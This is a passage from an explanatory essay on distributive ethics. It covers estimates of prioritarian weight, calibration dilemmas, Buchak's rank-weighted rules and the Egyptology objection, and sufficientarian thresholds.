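The same people cared far more about equality when the subject was cancer. Cropper and colleagues described two regions, one with nine times the risk of the other, and asked how high an equal risk could be before respondents would prefer the unequal risks. The median respondent accepted a 50% rise in the average risk. Nearly 30% chose equality even when it meant raising the safer region's risk to match the other's, which would make nobody safer. A prioritarian could never make that choice, so at least some of the public's concern for equality isn't concern for the worse off.

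A γ for income also measures something different from a γ for wellbeing, because it includes the falling value of money as well as any priority for the worse off. If wellbeing is income raised to the power 1 − η, with η between 0 and 1, and the prioritarian parameter for wellbeing is γ, then the combined aversion to unequal incomes is

η + γ(1 − η)

If η and γ are both 0.5, the result is 0.75. But a utilitarian who thinks η is 0.75 gets the same result without giving the worse off any priority.

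Layard and Oparina say their estimate of 0.48 is not very different from the 0.1 to 0.5 that surveys about income transfers usually find. The similarity means little, because the income figures should also reflect the fact that extra money adds less wellbeing the richer someone is. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a utilitarian has an aversion to income inequality of 1. Someone whose answers imply 0.07 must either reject that logarithmic relationship or care about something besides wellbeing, such as what the richer household has earned.

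### Why the methods disagree

Layard and Oparina point out that, whether the question is about wellbeing or income, people give less priority to the worse off when they value gains or transfers directly than when they choose between whole distributions or lotteries.

People who might end up in the society they choose may be protecting themselves. Cooper and colleagues told participants that the policy would affect them too, in a way they couldn't foresee. But self-protection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same participants also made gambles that affected only their own lives, and 73% were more cautious for society than for themselves.

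People also tend to treat tiny probabilities as larger than they are. A participant who refuses a policy because one person in a million would be worse off may be reacting to a risk that feels like one in a thousand. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for this with figures from earlier research on gambling, the amount people would give up for equality fell from 0.46–1.76 points of life satisfaction to 0.30–0.74. They had to extrapolate far beyond the probabilities anyone has tested.

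The gambles also differ from Layard and Oparina's survey in always offering perfect equality as one option, which may attract people who dislike gaps. The survey's respondents saw no gaps between people, only a person at some level who could rise by a point. It therefore comes closer to testing the Priority View, much as Parfit did by taking the healthy sibling out of the story. But a weakness of the survey is that a respondent could match the strongest results from the gambles only by rating the top steps at about 2 out of 100, on a scale where zero meant "not at all important". Few people may want to say that about somebody's happiness, however strongly they favour the worse off.

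The estimates move in the opposite direction when people can identify who loses. Del Campo and colleagues suspect this is due to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. Loss aversion makes any transfer look worse, because someone must lose for anyone to gain. Nobody loses in Layard and Oparina's survey, so loss aversion can't explain why their figure is lower than Cooper and colleagues' figure.

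### Should public opinion decide?

Layard and Oparina accept that the choice of γ is an ethical question without a scientific answer. They argue that political decisions should still take account of public opinion, and they use the median because they find it reasonable for the median voter's view to be decisive.

Adler and Treich reject a related step in the economics of climate change, where some economists infer how much a society should care about future people from how much it now saves. Like David Hume, they hold that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They add that impartiality is so demanding that people and governments almost always fall short of it, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what it requires. Del Campo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies reflect what people believe to be good, since taxes also reflect who has power. They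 still find such estimates useful, because policies that emerge from a democratic process may express what a society values, and because a government may want to apply the same γ to climate policy as to taxes.

A survey about strangers avoids part of Adler and Treich's criticism, because respondents have nothing to gain from their answers. But the low γ among the most satisfied respondents suggests that people don't entirely set their own position aside. The larger problem is that the public may have no stable opinion to follow. If its γ is about 0.5 when people rate gains and above 1.8 when they choose between policies, the estimate depends largely on how the question is asked.

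A government can have a reason to use its citizens' weights even if they are mistaken, just as it has a reason to respect an election. This reason concerns who is entitled to decide, so it has little force for a private donor or a philosopher who wants to know which outcome is better.

The alternative is to derive γ from principles, but the available ones leave a wide range. Pigou-Dalton requires only that γ be above zero. A stronger principle holds that taking some percentage of a richer person's consumption is an improvement if it raises a poorer person's consumption by the same percentage. If one person has 100,000 pounds and another has 10,000, taking 10,000 from the first is then worthwhile even if only 1,000 reaches the second. Del Campo and colleagues report that this principle requires γ to be above 2, and that a weaker version requires it to be at least 1. Anyone who thinks losing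 90% of the transfer is too much will reject the principle, so it mostly restates the question of how much extra weight the worse off should get. None of the principles they reviewed sets an upper limit on γ.

### Small inequalities and large ones

If neither surveys nor principles fix γ, a prioritarian can consult their own reactions to simple cases, as Parfit recommended. Nebel and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, show that this method can go badly wrong. They adapt an argument about gambling that the economist Matthew Rabin made in 2000.

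Suppose Ann and Bob can both have a wellbeing of 50, or Ann can have 49.1 and Bob 51. The second outcome has 0.1 more total wellbeing, but it seems reasonable to prefer the equal one. Now suppose a prioritarian would make the same choice at every level w, preferring (w, w) to (w − 0.9, w + 1). We can derive the consequences in four steps.

1. The unit that Bob would gain above w must count for less than the 0.9 units that Ann would lose just below w.
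2. Those 0.9 units are the top part of the unit between w − 1 and w. Since g is concave, they count for at most nine tenths of that unit. Each unit of wellbeing therefore counts for less than nine tenths of the unit below it.
3. The weights above w shrink so fast that their total has a limit. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, all the wellbeing that Bob could ever gain counts for less than ten times Ann's 0.9 units.
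4. Below w, the weights grow just as fast. The eight units immediately below w together count for more than thirteen times Ann's 0.9 units.

No gain for Bob can therefore outweigh a loss of 8 for Ann. The prioritarian must prefer both at 50 to Ann at 42 and Bob at a billion. Because g depends only on each person's own level, the prioritarian must also prefer a whole population at 50 to the same population with half at 42 and half at a billion.

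Even if the preference holds only up to level 100, the prioritarian must still rank everyone at 75 above half at 55 and half at 977. Limiting the preference in this way allows for the objection that nobody should be so concerned about a gap of 1.9 between people who are doing extremely well. If Ann's possible loss is 0.75 instead of 0.9, the 977 rises to about 1.67 million.

For the power family, a single choice is enough to constrain choices at every level of wellbeing, because the rule's preferences stay the same when all levels rise or fall in proportion. Somebody who prefers two people at 100 to one at 99.05 and one at 101 must also refuse to let half a population lose 20%, however much the other half would gain and whatever level everyone starts from.

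The median γ of 5.36 in the Dutch health survey leads to a result of this kind. A population in which everyone has 70 healthy years ranks above one in which half have 59, however many the other half have. Probably few respondents would have endorsed that ranking, although their choices between programmes looked moderate.

A low γ avoids these extremes. Under the square-root rule, a gain of 8.7 for Bob makes up for a loss of 8 for Ann when both start at 50. But the rule also ranks Ann at 49.1 and Bob at 51 above both at 50, which contradicts the judgement that started the argument. A prioritarian who chooses a low γ will agree with utilitarians in nearly every case where people have similar levels of wellbeing and the stakes are small.

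One can also doubt the intuitions, since nobody has a clear idea of a life at level 977, let alone a billion, and a unit has no natural size. Nebel and Stefánsson answer that a prioritarian who distrusts all such judgements has no basis for choosing a particular γ. That is too strong, since somebody can trust their reactions to ordinary lives and distrust them for lives no human has had. But the 70 and 59 healthy years in the Dutch case are ordinary enough, and even a modest extension beyond normal lifespans for the other half couldn't compensate for the loss. Nebel and Stefánsson are inclined to keep both intuitions and give up the formula. On their view, if the worse off should have priority, the value of an outcome can't be a sum of terms that each depend on one person's level alone.

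## Should a person's weight depend on how well off other people are?

Rank-dependent rules weight a person's gain by how their wellbeing ranks against other people's instead of by its level, which fits Nebel and Stefánsson's suggestion. Someone at 50 gets the largest weight if everyone else is at 100 and the smallest if everyone else is at 10. If everybody's wellbeing rises by 30 units, or doubles, all the weights stay the same.

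Some of our concern for the poor seems to depend on how well off other people are. Buchak cites Larry Temkin's remark that a typical poor American moves us because she is worse off than others in her society, although she is very well off by historical standards. A prioritarian who considers only her own level of wellbeing has to say that the same gain would have mattered more for a typical person in most earlier centuries.

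Rank weights also handle Ann and Bob, the pair in Nebel and Stefánsson's dilemma, better than a concave g does. Suppose the worse-off person has a weight of 1.2 and the better-off person a weight of 1. Then an outcome with both at 50 ranks above one with Ann at 49.1 and Bob at 51, because Ann's loss of 0.9 counts for 1.08 and Bob's gain of 1 counts for 1. But a loss of 8 for Ann counts for only 9.6, so any gain for Bob above 9.6 outweighs it.

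The problem returns in larger populations. Suppose that, at every position in the order, a loss of 0.9 to one person outweighs a gain of 1 to the next person up. Each person's weight must then be less than nine tenths of the weight of the person just below, so everyone above the worst-off person has a combined weight of less than nine times that person's. The rule therefore forbids lowering the worst-off person's wellbeing by 9 to raise everyone else's by 1, even if there are eight billion other people.

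### A cautious choice on a stranger's behalf

The best-known argument for rank weights revises Harsanyi's veil of ignorance. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, starts from five premises:

1. Everyone behind the veil assigns the same wellbeing level to a given life.
2. Everyone has an equal chance of being each person.
3. A rational chooser may give worse possibilities more weight than their probability, and better ones less.
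4. We should assume that the choosers are as cautious as a reasonable person can be.
5. Their choices determine how a society should distribute wellbeing.

She takes the first two from Harsanyi without defending them. To illustrate the third, she describes someone whose dull job guarantees a life at wellbeing level 4 and who could instead join a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of leading to a life at level 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected value is 4.01, slightly more than the job's.

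The same gamble can be read in layers. The start-up guarantees 1 unit, with an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a last unit. A cautious person might square each probability, which gives

1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) = 3.10

and keep the job. Buchak holds that this is perfectly rational. Knowing how good each result is and how likely it is doesn't settle how to trade the bad scenarios against the good ones.

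Rational people can therefore differ in caution, and the fourth premise specifies one attitude for everybody. Suppose an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and ease a pulled muscle a little. You might reasonably risk heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance unless you know that they would take the risk. Heat is fine if a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely. Learning that most people would risk heat is no reason to impose it on someone who might be in the cautious minority, even though learning that most people like chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate ice cream for someone whose preferences you don't know.

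Behind the veil, each person's life is one of the possible results, so the weights on bad scenarios become weights on badly-off people. If the choosers square probabilities, four people get weights in the proportions 7, 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off. In the four-person example, option D then ranks first with a weighted total of 68, followed by B with 67, A with 64 and C with 59. The rule is called "generalised Gini" because, with these odd-number weights, the weighted average equals the mean minus a penalty based on the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality. Option A has a mean of 6 and a Gini coefficient of one third, which lowers its weighted average to 4.

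Buchak's argument leaves open how much weight the worse off should get, because she draws no exact line between reasonable and excessive caution. She also notes that a different fourth premise would give a different rule. For example, if the choosers had the attitudes typical of real people, both the very worst off and the very best off would get extra weight.

A more basic doubt is whether choosing for a stranger resembles choosing for a society. When you choose cautiously for a stranger, any gain or loss falls on that one person, but when a society takes wellbeing from one person to help another, the loss and the gain fall on different people. Buchak accepts this difference and builds it into her view. She holds that people may take chances with their own lives, but that nobody may justify moving wellbeing from one person to another by appealing to a taste for risk, so distribution needs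 a single fixed attitude to risk.

Her second defence of the link is that we owe a justification to everyone who would have done better under another policy, and a stronger one to those who end up worse off. Better-off people can fairly easily accept losing 20 units so that the worse off gain 10, but perhaps not losing 2,000. A utilitarian will deny that the worse off are entitled to a stronger justification for an equal loss. A prioritarian can agree that they are, but take "worse off" to mean having a low level of wellbeing, so this defence supports priority in general more than it supports rank weights.

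Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that the equal-chance assumption is untenable. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that when outcomes are uncertain, the veil of ignorance argument leads to choices that violate the unanimous preferences of rational individuals.

### Weight without valuing equality

Buchak's later paper, *Relative Priority*, defends the rule without the veil of ignorance. It separates how good something is from how much it counts towards a total. Suppose a long jumper's score is two thirds of the best jump plus one third of the second best. The other jumps affect how much an eight-metre jump counts towards the score, but not how long it is. Similarly, other people's wellbeing affects how much a person's life counts towards how well the society is doing, but not how good that life is. The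 worse off count for more, but the gaps between people have no value or disvalue of their own. Philosophers had usually classed rank-dependent rules as egalitarian because they assumed that anyone who cares about rank must think inequality bad in itself. Under a rule of this kind, levelling down is never an improvement, since every weight is positive.

This analogy shows that the view is coherent, but gives little reason to believe the view. Engineers have a physical reason for looking at the weakest link. But Buchak says the connection between the goodness of a society and the lives of its worse-off members is conceptual, and a utilitarian or prioritarian can deny this connection.

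She has a stronger argument against prioritarianism, based on a world that contains only Ann. Raising Ann's wellbeing from 100 to 200 is exactly as good for her as raising it from 200 to 300, so a stranger who cares only about Ann should have equally strong reasons to help her in either case. But a prioritarian has more reason to help with the first rise. Under a rank-dependent rule, Ann's gains always have the same weight because she is the whole population. The rule also doesn't need a wellbeing scale with a true zero.

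Many people nevertheless feel that relieving someone's constant hunger matters more than helping someone who is comfortable, even if nobody else exists. Buchak replies that we tend to compare the wrong benefits. A daily sandwich helps a starving person enormously. Helping someone with enough food, a low-paid job and a minor ailment by the same amount might require curing the ailment and drastically raising their pay. Once she imagines a change that large, Buchak finds it hard to believe that the sandwich matters more. Holtug makes the same comparison using the case of Friedrich, who gets an equal benefit in a bad life or a good one, but reaches the opposite conclusion.

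For readers who side with Holtug, Buchak suggests a hybrid that applies rank weights to g(w) instead of w. The hybrid gives a person extra weight both for having a low level of wellbeing and for ranking below others. If g is a power function, the hybrid again requires a wellbeing scale with a true zero. Other people's levels still affect each person's weight.

### The Egyptology objection

The main complaint against rank weights is that they make a person's weight depend on how well off other people are. McMahan raised an early form of this objection in his review essay *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), against the view that we should maximise average wellbeing over everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were, because a child who would raise a low average would lower a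 high one. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, credit McMahan with the objection and Parfit with its usual form. Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that research into ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

When the population is fixed, the average no longer has this problem, but rank-dependent rules still do. Suppose Able's wellbeing is 50 and Baker's is 100, and a government can make a transfer that would put Able at 54 and Baker at 90. A third person, Rick, lives on another continent and will never be affected. The rule assigns weights of 3, 2 and 1, from the worst off person to the best off.

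| Rick's level | No transfer | Transfer | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 228 | no transfer |
| 70 | 390 | 392 | transfer |
| 120 | 470 | 462 | no transfer |

Able gains 4 and Baker loses 10, so the transfer is an improvement only if Able's weight is more than 2.5 times Baker's. With Rick at 70, between the two, Able has three times Baker's weight. With Rick at 10, Able is second-worst off and has only twice Baker's weight. With Rick at 120, Able has one and a half times Baker's weight. The government therefore has to know how well off Rick is before it can decide, even though nothing it does will affect him, and even if he died in Egypt four thousand years ago.

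A prioritarian only has to compare g(54) − g(50) with g(100) − g(90). In the power family, the transfer is an improvement if γ is above about 1.52, whatever Rick's level of wellbeing.

Buchak accepts reversals of this kind and gives an example of her own. She replies that "better" always means better for a particular group. Which outcome is better for Able and Baker doesn't depend on Rick, but a different outcome may be better for all three. She sees nothing odd in Rick's level affecting what is better for all three, since he is one of them. When his level changes, so does Able's position in the group, and therefore how much Able's wellbeing counts toward the group's.

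The reply makes the view consistent, but the government still has to choose. Buchak compares this choice to the conflict between what is good for one's family and what is good for one's country. Such conflicts usually arise because some people in the larger group would lose. Buchak acknowledges that Rick loses nothing, so it is harder to see why including him should change what anyone does.

Someone who thinks inequality is bad wherever it occurs can accept the reversal more directly. If the gaps between all people matter, Rick's life affects how equal the world is, however far away he is. But valuing equality doesn't require a rule that depends on Rick, since an egalitarian can also accept a prioritarian ranking, as Nagel's choice showed.

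### What a decision-maker needs to know

Separability also has a practical advantage. A hospital choosing between two treatments for a hundred patients can apply a prioritarian rule if it knows how well off each patient is and how each treatment would affect them. It can ignore everyone else. Under a rank-dependent rule, it also has to know where each patient ranks among everyone whose wellbeing counts.

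For a national population, this is less demanding than it sounds. With the squared probabilities from Buchak's example, a person's weight in a large population is proportional to the share of people who are better off. Someone worse off than 88% of the population has 8.8 times the weight of someone worse off than 10%. A survey can provide those shares, and a single hospital's decisions will hardly change them.

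The requirement is much harder to meet if the group includes past and future people. Suppose a thousand people will live in the future for every person alive today, and all of them will be better off than anyone now. At least 99.9% of the population is then better off than any given person alive today, so the weights of people alive today are almost equal and the rule treats them nearly as utilitarianism would. If future people will be worse off than anyone now, today's worst off have many times the weight of today's best off. So whether to tax Baker for Able's benefit would depend on a forecast about the distant future.

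McMahan considers a defence of the timeless average: any theory that judges acts by their consequences needs information nobody has, so a decision-maker can only approximate. The same defence would apply to rank weights, but it is weaker there because a prioritarian needs forecasts only about people whom the choice might affect. This practical advantage doesn't show that separability is morally correct, however. If remote people do matter to the comparison, ignoring them is a mistake, even if it is convenient.

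### Limiting the group

One way defenders of rank weights can try to exclude Rick is to count only the people whom the choice affects. Buchak mentions this option and says it fits a view on which people have competing claims and those with nothing at stake have none. With weights of 2 and 1 for the remaining pair, the scores are 200 without the transfer and 198 with it, so Baker keeps his 10 units.

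This limit can make the ranking circular. Suppose Rick is at 70 and a third option raises him by 0.01 but leaves Able and Baker as they are.

- Raising Rick is better than doing nothing, because he gains and nobody loses.
- Doing nothing is better than the transfer, by 200 to 198, because only Able and Baker have anything at stake.
- The transfer is better than raising Rick, by 392 to 390.02, because his hundredth of a unit now brings him into the comparison.

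Each option is worse than one of the others, so the rule can't say which is best.

Another proposal is to compare people only with their own generation. Tarsney and colleagues examine a rule that does this by averaging wellbeing within each generation and adding up the averages. They object that an ancient Mesoamerican had no more reason than we do to consider the wellbeing of ancient Egyptians, even though they were her contemporaries. They also show that the rule can favour making everyone worse off. Suppose two people with wellbeing levels of 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one person at 11 is born in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If everyone's wellbeing is lowered by 1 and the person at 21 is instead born in the second period, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

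Weighting people by rank can still favor an outcome that is worse for everybody. If the worse off person in a pair gets three quarters of the weight and the better off person gets one quarter, that outcome totals 42.5 and the alternative totals 34.5.

It is more plausible to compare people who trade with each other, share a government or have some other morally important relationship. Tarsney and colleagues agree that a neighbour's wellbeing is relevant in a way that an ancient Egyptian's isn't. But these relationships don't divide people into separate groups. Able may trade with Rick, and Rick with somebody Able has no connection to, so somebody has to decide where the group ends.

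An official can often determine the result by choosing whom to count. If Rick is at 70, an official who wants the transfer can include him and report a total of 392 with the transfer and 390 without it, while one who wants to protect Baker can leave Rick out and report 198 with the transfer and 200 without it. The official must also choose the weights for the smaller group, and weights of 3 and 1 would favour the transfer again, by 252 to 250.

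The official can change the relative weights even more when there are more people to include or exclude. Suppose the group consists of Able, Baker and 98 others, with weights from 100 down to 1. If the others all have levels between 54 and 90, Able's weight is 100 times Baker's. If the others all have levels above 100, Able's weight is 100 and Baker's is 99. An official could get either result by drawing a district's border around different neighbours, without misreporting anybody's wellbeing.

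McMahan found the same weakness in the average. In his example, a society can add either 100,000 people at level 5 or 1,000 people at level 50. It has data on 10,000 living people and a million people from the recent past, all at level 1. If only the living count, adding the larger group gives an average of 4.64 and adding the smaller group gives 5.45, so the smaller group is better. If the past people count too, the averages are 1.36 and 1.05, so the larger group is better.

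A law could fix the group in advance, for instance as all residents of a country, so that officials couldn't redraw it for each decision. But a merger with a neighbouring country could still change whether Baker should give up 10 units for Able, even if it left everyone's wellbeing unchanged. An official with a separable rule can still cheat by ignoring people whom the choice harms, but can't change the answer by adding or removing people whom it doesn't affect.

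## Should priority end once people have enough?

Under a prioritarian or rank-dependent rule, a worse-off person's gains count for more no matter how well off everybody is. If one person is at 80 and another at 90 on a scale where 5 is enough, gains to the person at 80 still get extra weight. Sufficientarians think this priority should end at some level of wellbeing.

In his 1987 article *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, Harry Frankfurt argued that economic equality has no moral importance of its own, and that each person should simply have enough. He thought basic moral principles should rest on absolute judgements, not comparisons. In a later passage that Alcantud and colleagues quote, he wrote that the genuine concern is "whether people have good lives". Prioritarians also care about absolute levels, so they can accept all of this argument against egalitarianism and still hold that a unit of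 wellbeing matters slightly more at 80 than at 90.

One of Frankfurt's examples shows why a threshold can matter. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and only forty units exist. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, while giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. But this threshold is an amount of medicine, not a level of wellbeing. In terms of wellbeing, the choice is between two deaths and ten, and utilitarianism, leximin and every prioritarian rule favour saving the eight. So the example gives no reason to set a threshold for wellbeing.

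Roger Crisp tried to give such a reason in 2003. He imagined offering fine wine to either rich or super-rich people in Beverly Hills, and denied that the rich had any priority over the super-rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained this by saying that we feel compassion for the poor but not for the rich, so "enough" is the level above which we no longer feel compassion. The result is the absolute-priority rule from the four-person example, which is prioritarian below that level and utilitarian above it.

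A prioritarian can reply that the wine example can't settle whether priority ends. If the rich are at 80 and the super-rich at 90, the square-root rule gives a unit of wellbeing for the rich only 1.06 times the weight of a unit for the super-rich. Few people could tell from their reaction to the example whether the right figure is 1.06 or exactly 1.

### Who accepts which thesis?

The survey by Basili and colleagues shows that nearly all sufficientarians accept some form of Casal's positive thesis, which concerns lifting people to the sufficiency threshold. They disagree about her negative thesis, which concerns distribution above it. Casal herself is a critic of sufficientarianism.

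| Writer | Positive thesis | Negative thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt (1987) | accepts | accepts |
| Crisp (2003) | accepts, with absolute priority | accepts |
| Yitzhak Benbaji (2005, 2006) | applies it at several lines, with most priority below the lowest | applies it only between neighbouring lines |
| Robert Huseby (2010) | applies it at a line of contentment | applies it at the same line |
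| Huseby (2020) | applies it at a lower line | applies it at a higher line |
| Liam Shields (2012) | accepts | rejects: reasons to help become weaker at the line but don't disappear |
| Lasse Nielsen (2019) | accepts | accepts, with a line so high that no reasons of justice remain above it |

Huseby's earlier version also has a second, lower line at basic needs, below which people may deserve further priority. His later version leaves a middle band to which neither thesis applies. Anyone who adopts that version still needs a rule for the band, which could be a prioritarian sum.

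### From the headcount to Brown's rule

The philosopher Campbell Brown proposed in 2005 keeping absolute priority below the line and continuing ordinary priority above it. His rule is called prioritarianism with a lexical threshold, where "lexical" means that wellbeing above the line only breaks ties. The first score is the same as in Crisp's version, but the second also applies a concave function g to wellbeing.

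The following comparisons show how the formal versions differ. The line is at 5, and g is the square root.

| Choice | Headcount | Total shortfall | Crisp's version | Brown's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 16) or (10, 10) | equal | equal | (5, 16) | (10, 10) |
| (3, 5) or (3.5, 4.5) | (3, 5) | equal | (3.5, 4.5) | (3.5, 4.5) |
| (4, 100) or (4.1, 5) | equal | (4.1, 5) | (4.1, 5) | (4.1, 5) |

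In the first row, everyone has enough, so the headcount and the total shortfall rank the outcomes equally. Crisp's version adds up the levels and ranks the outcome with a total of 21 above the one with 20. Brown's adds up the square roots and ranks the outcome with a total of 6.32 above the one with 6.24. Of the five axioms from the start of this comparison, Brown's version violates only continuity.

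Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, describe a class of rules that contains both Crisp's and Brown's versions. Their central axiom, absolute priority, says that an outcome that is better for the people below the line is better overall, and that the wellbeing of people above the line counts only when outcomes tie below it. Together with nine other axioms, including strong Pareto and separability, this leads to two scores, one for each side of the line.

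The first score can include a fixed penalty for each person below the line, as well as the depth of their shortfall. Without the penalty, it works as it does in Crisp's and Brown's versions. As the penalty grows, the number of people below the line matters more, and the headcount is the limiting case.

A further axiom removes the penalty. Under this axiom, moving wellbeing from someone at or above the line to someone worse off is an improvement, even if the giver falls below the line. In the table's second row, such a transfer turns (3, 5) into (3.5, 4.5). This raises the sum of square roots by 0.024 but puts a second person below the line. With a penalty of 0.1 per person, the transfer would count as a loss. Any positive penalty would outweigh the gain from a small enough transfer of this kind, so only a penalty of zero satisfies the axiom.

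### What supports the headcount?

The headcount violates strong Pareto and Pigou-Dalton, yet several sets of axioms lead to it and to no other rule.

Alcantud and colleagues measure wellbeing from 0 to 1 and impose four conditions. These include two familiar ones, separability and the requirement that raising people's wellbeing never make an outcome worse. A third requires that there be some level such that having everyone at it is better than having one person below it and all the others at any common level, however high.

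Their fourth condition, absolute individual improvement, is more unusual. Suppose (0.9, 0.2) ranks above (0.1, 0.4), as it does under the sum, and then only the first person's levels change, to 1 in the first outcome and 0.95 in the second. Under the condition, the ranking can't reverse, so (1, 0.2) must be at least as good as (0.95, 0.4). A gain of 0.05 for somebody near the top then makes up for a loss of 0.2 for somebody near the bottom. The idea is that reaching the best possible life is an improvement that can't count against a person, but few people who care about poverty would accept this consequence. Alcantud and colleagues, who don't defend the four conditions as desirable, point out that anyone who finds one of them unacceptable must reject the headcount.

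They also derive the headcount from a liberal principle called noninterference, which replaces the fourth condition and the one about raising wellbeing. Suppose society prefers one outcome to another, and then one person's wellbeing either rises in both or falls in both, while nobody else's changes. If that person is still better off in the outcome society preferred, society must not switch to preferring the other. The principle comes from John Stuart Mill's view that society should leave people alone in matters that affect only themselves.

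A sufficientarian who keeps this liberal defence can't also repair the headcount with a tie-breaker that counts gains above the line. Mariotti and Veneziani had earlier proved that any ranking that respects noninterference and always prefers an outcome in which everyone is better off must follow a single dictator.

In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Chambers and Ye (2023) rank outcomes by what each person has, such as food and clean water, without assuming wellbeing numbers or a sufficiency line. Their main axiom, sufficientarian judgment, says that if everyone starts with the same share and a change to Alice's makes society worse off, no change to Bob's can then make society better off. Together with separability and symmetry (it doesn't matter who has which share), this axiom implies the headcount rule.

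The core of the proof is to suppose that there are three grades of share, good, middling and poor, and derive a contradiction. Everyone starts at middling, and then Alice drops to poor, which is a loss. By the axiom, moving Bob from middling to good can't then make society better off. By separability, if this move is ever an improvement, it is an improvement whatever Alice has. It is therefore never an improvement, which contradicts good being better than middling. So there can be at most two grades, "enough" and "not enough".

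The axiom goes beyond giving Alice priority, because it gives Bob's gain no value once she has lost. Chambers and Ye also study a weaker axiom, under which Bob's gain counts for something but never fully makes up for Alice's loss. For two people, the weaker axiom leads to leximin instead of the headcount. Basili and colleagues add that the original axiom doesn't guarantee that "enough" is a lot. The same result holds if the favoured shares are those below a maximum. Chambers and Ye exclude this case in economic settings by requiring that more goods never make things worse.

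### A hundredth of a unit below the line

An agency with a limited budget and a headcount target has an incentive to help people just below the line and neglect those far below it, as in option C of the four-person example. Neither total shortfall nor absolute priority creates this incentive.

Absolute priority has a different problem. Suppose an agent can either raise one person's wellbeing from 4.90 to 4.91 or raise a million people's from 5 to 50. Crisp's and Brown's formulas both rank the first option higher. They also rank lowering a million people from 50 to 5 as an improvement if it raises the one person from 4.90 to 4.91.

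Crisp anticipated such cases and gave no priority to trivial benefits below the line. But this exception is hard to combine with a consistent ranking. If somebody at 3 loses a trivial 0.01 and somebody far above the line gains 1, the change is an improvement because the gain is larger than the loss. After a hundred such changes, the first person is at 2 and people above the line have gained 100 units. If each change was an improvement, so was the whole series. Yet a full unit is not a trivial loss at that level, so under absolute priority the same result is worse.

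Compassion doesn't clearly support absolute priority for people below the threshold. If compassion fades as people approach a threshold of 5, an observer feels almost none for someone at 4.99. It would be strange for so weak a feeling to justify a priority that no gain to people at 5 could outweigh.

Basili and colleagues point out that the usual technical objection, about continuity, disappears if people's circumstances come in a finite number of steps, since there are then no arbitrarily small changes. The moral objection remains, because a single step below the threshold still outweighs a million steps above it.

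Shields's version avoids giving absolute priority to gains below the line. It can be formalised by giving each unit of wellbeing below the line three times the weight of a unit above it, so that a gain of 0.01 below the line outweighs only gains of up to 0.03 above it. If weights also fall gradually on each side of the line, the result is a prioritarian rule with a sharp drop in weight at the line. Sakamoto similarly uses a broader class of rules, which can approximate egalitarian, prioritarian and sufficientarian rankings, to argue that these theories differ only in how strongly they respond to inequality and poverty. His conclusion doesn't fit absolute priority, because with any finite weight, large enough gains above the line outweigh a gain below it.

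### Long lives

Nils Holtug tests the negative thesis with a case in which everyone has enough. People are all equally well off at every moment of life, so lifetime wellbeing is proportional to length of life, and 100 good years are exactly enough. In one outcome, half the population lives 100 years and the other half lives 300. In the other, everyone lives 200 years. Crisp's version ranks the two equally, because the totals are the same and nobody is below the line. If the longer lives lasted 301 years, Crisp's version would favour the unequal outcome.

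Holtug thinks the equal outcome is better. If a drug could prolong life, there would be reason to share it equally instead of giving it all to half the population. Brown's version and every prioritarian rule also rank the equal outcome higher. The case is awkward for Crisp, who has suggested that eighty years of high-quality life is plenty for anyone.

A sufficientarian could raise the line, but Holtug could then rebuild the example with lives one, two and three times as long as the new line requires. If 300 good years were enough, the comparison would be between 300 and 900 years and 600 for everyone. The intuition probably weakens as the numbers grow, since nobody knows what a life of 900 years would be like. But a line high enough to avoid the objection would leave everyone who has ever lived below it, so the negative thesis would never apply.

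Another reply is that sharing the drug equally is a matter of fairness between people with equal claims to it, and has nothing to do with anyone being badly off. Crisp's version could then use equality to break ties. That would favour 200 years each over 100 and 300, but not over 100 and 301, where the total is higher. To get the second case right, fairness would have to outweigh some wellbeing above the line, which contradicts the negative thesis.

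### Where should the line be?

The thesis of absolute priority below the line favors a low line, while the thesis of indifference above it favors a high one. If "enough" means food, shelter and basic health, absolute priority for people below the line is easier to accept, but it is hard to believe that somebody barely above it has no more claim to help than a billionaire. If "enough" means a flourishing life, indifference above the line is more plausible, but people with fairly good lives then have absolute priority over those with slightly better ones. Huseby uses two lines to address this difficulty.

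Writers have proposed several standards:

- Frankfurt, writing about money, says a person has enough when it is reasonable for them to be content with no more.
- Crisp relies on the compassion of an impartial spectator, an idea he takes from Adam Smith.
- Huseby (2010) places the higher line at contentment with one's life and the lower one at basic human needs.
- Nicole Hassoun (2021) asks what a reasonable, free and caring person would consider necessary for a minimally good life.
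- Dick Timmer (2022) leaves the decision to fair democratic procedures.

The first four describe the line without giving a number, so two careful people could apply the same one and disagree. A further weakness of contentment is that people can learn to be content with very little.

Basili and colleagues consider how a group might reach a decision, starting from yes-or-no judgements about whether each person has enough. They impose three conditions: having more never turns a yes into a no, the judgement about one person doesn't depend on what others have, and the same standard applies to everyone. Any set of judgements that meets these conditions is equivalent to a list of minimum combinations, any of which counts as enough, for example good health with a modest income or fair health with a higher one. Anyone who judges consistently in this way has therefore set a threshold, even if they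 have never stated it.

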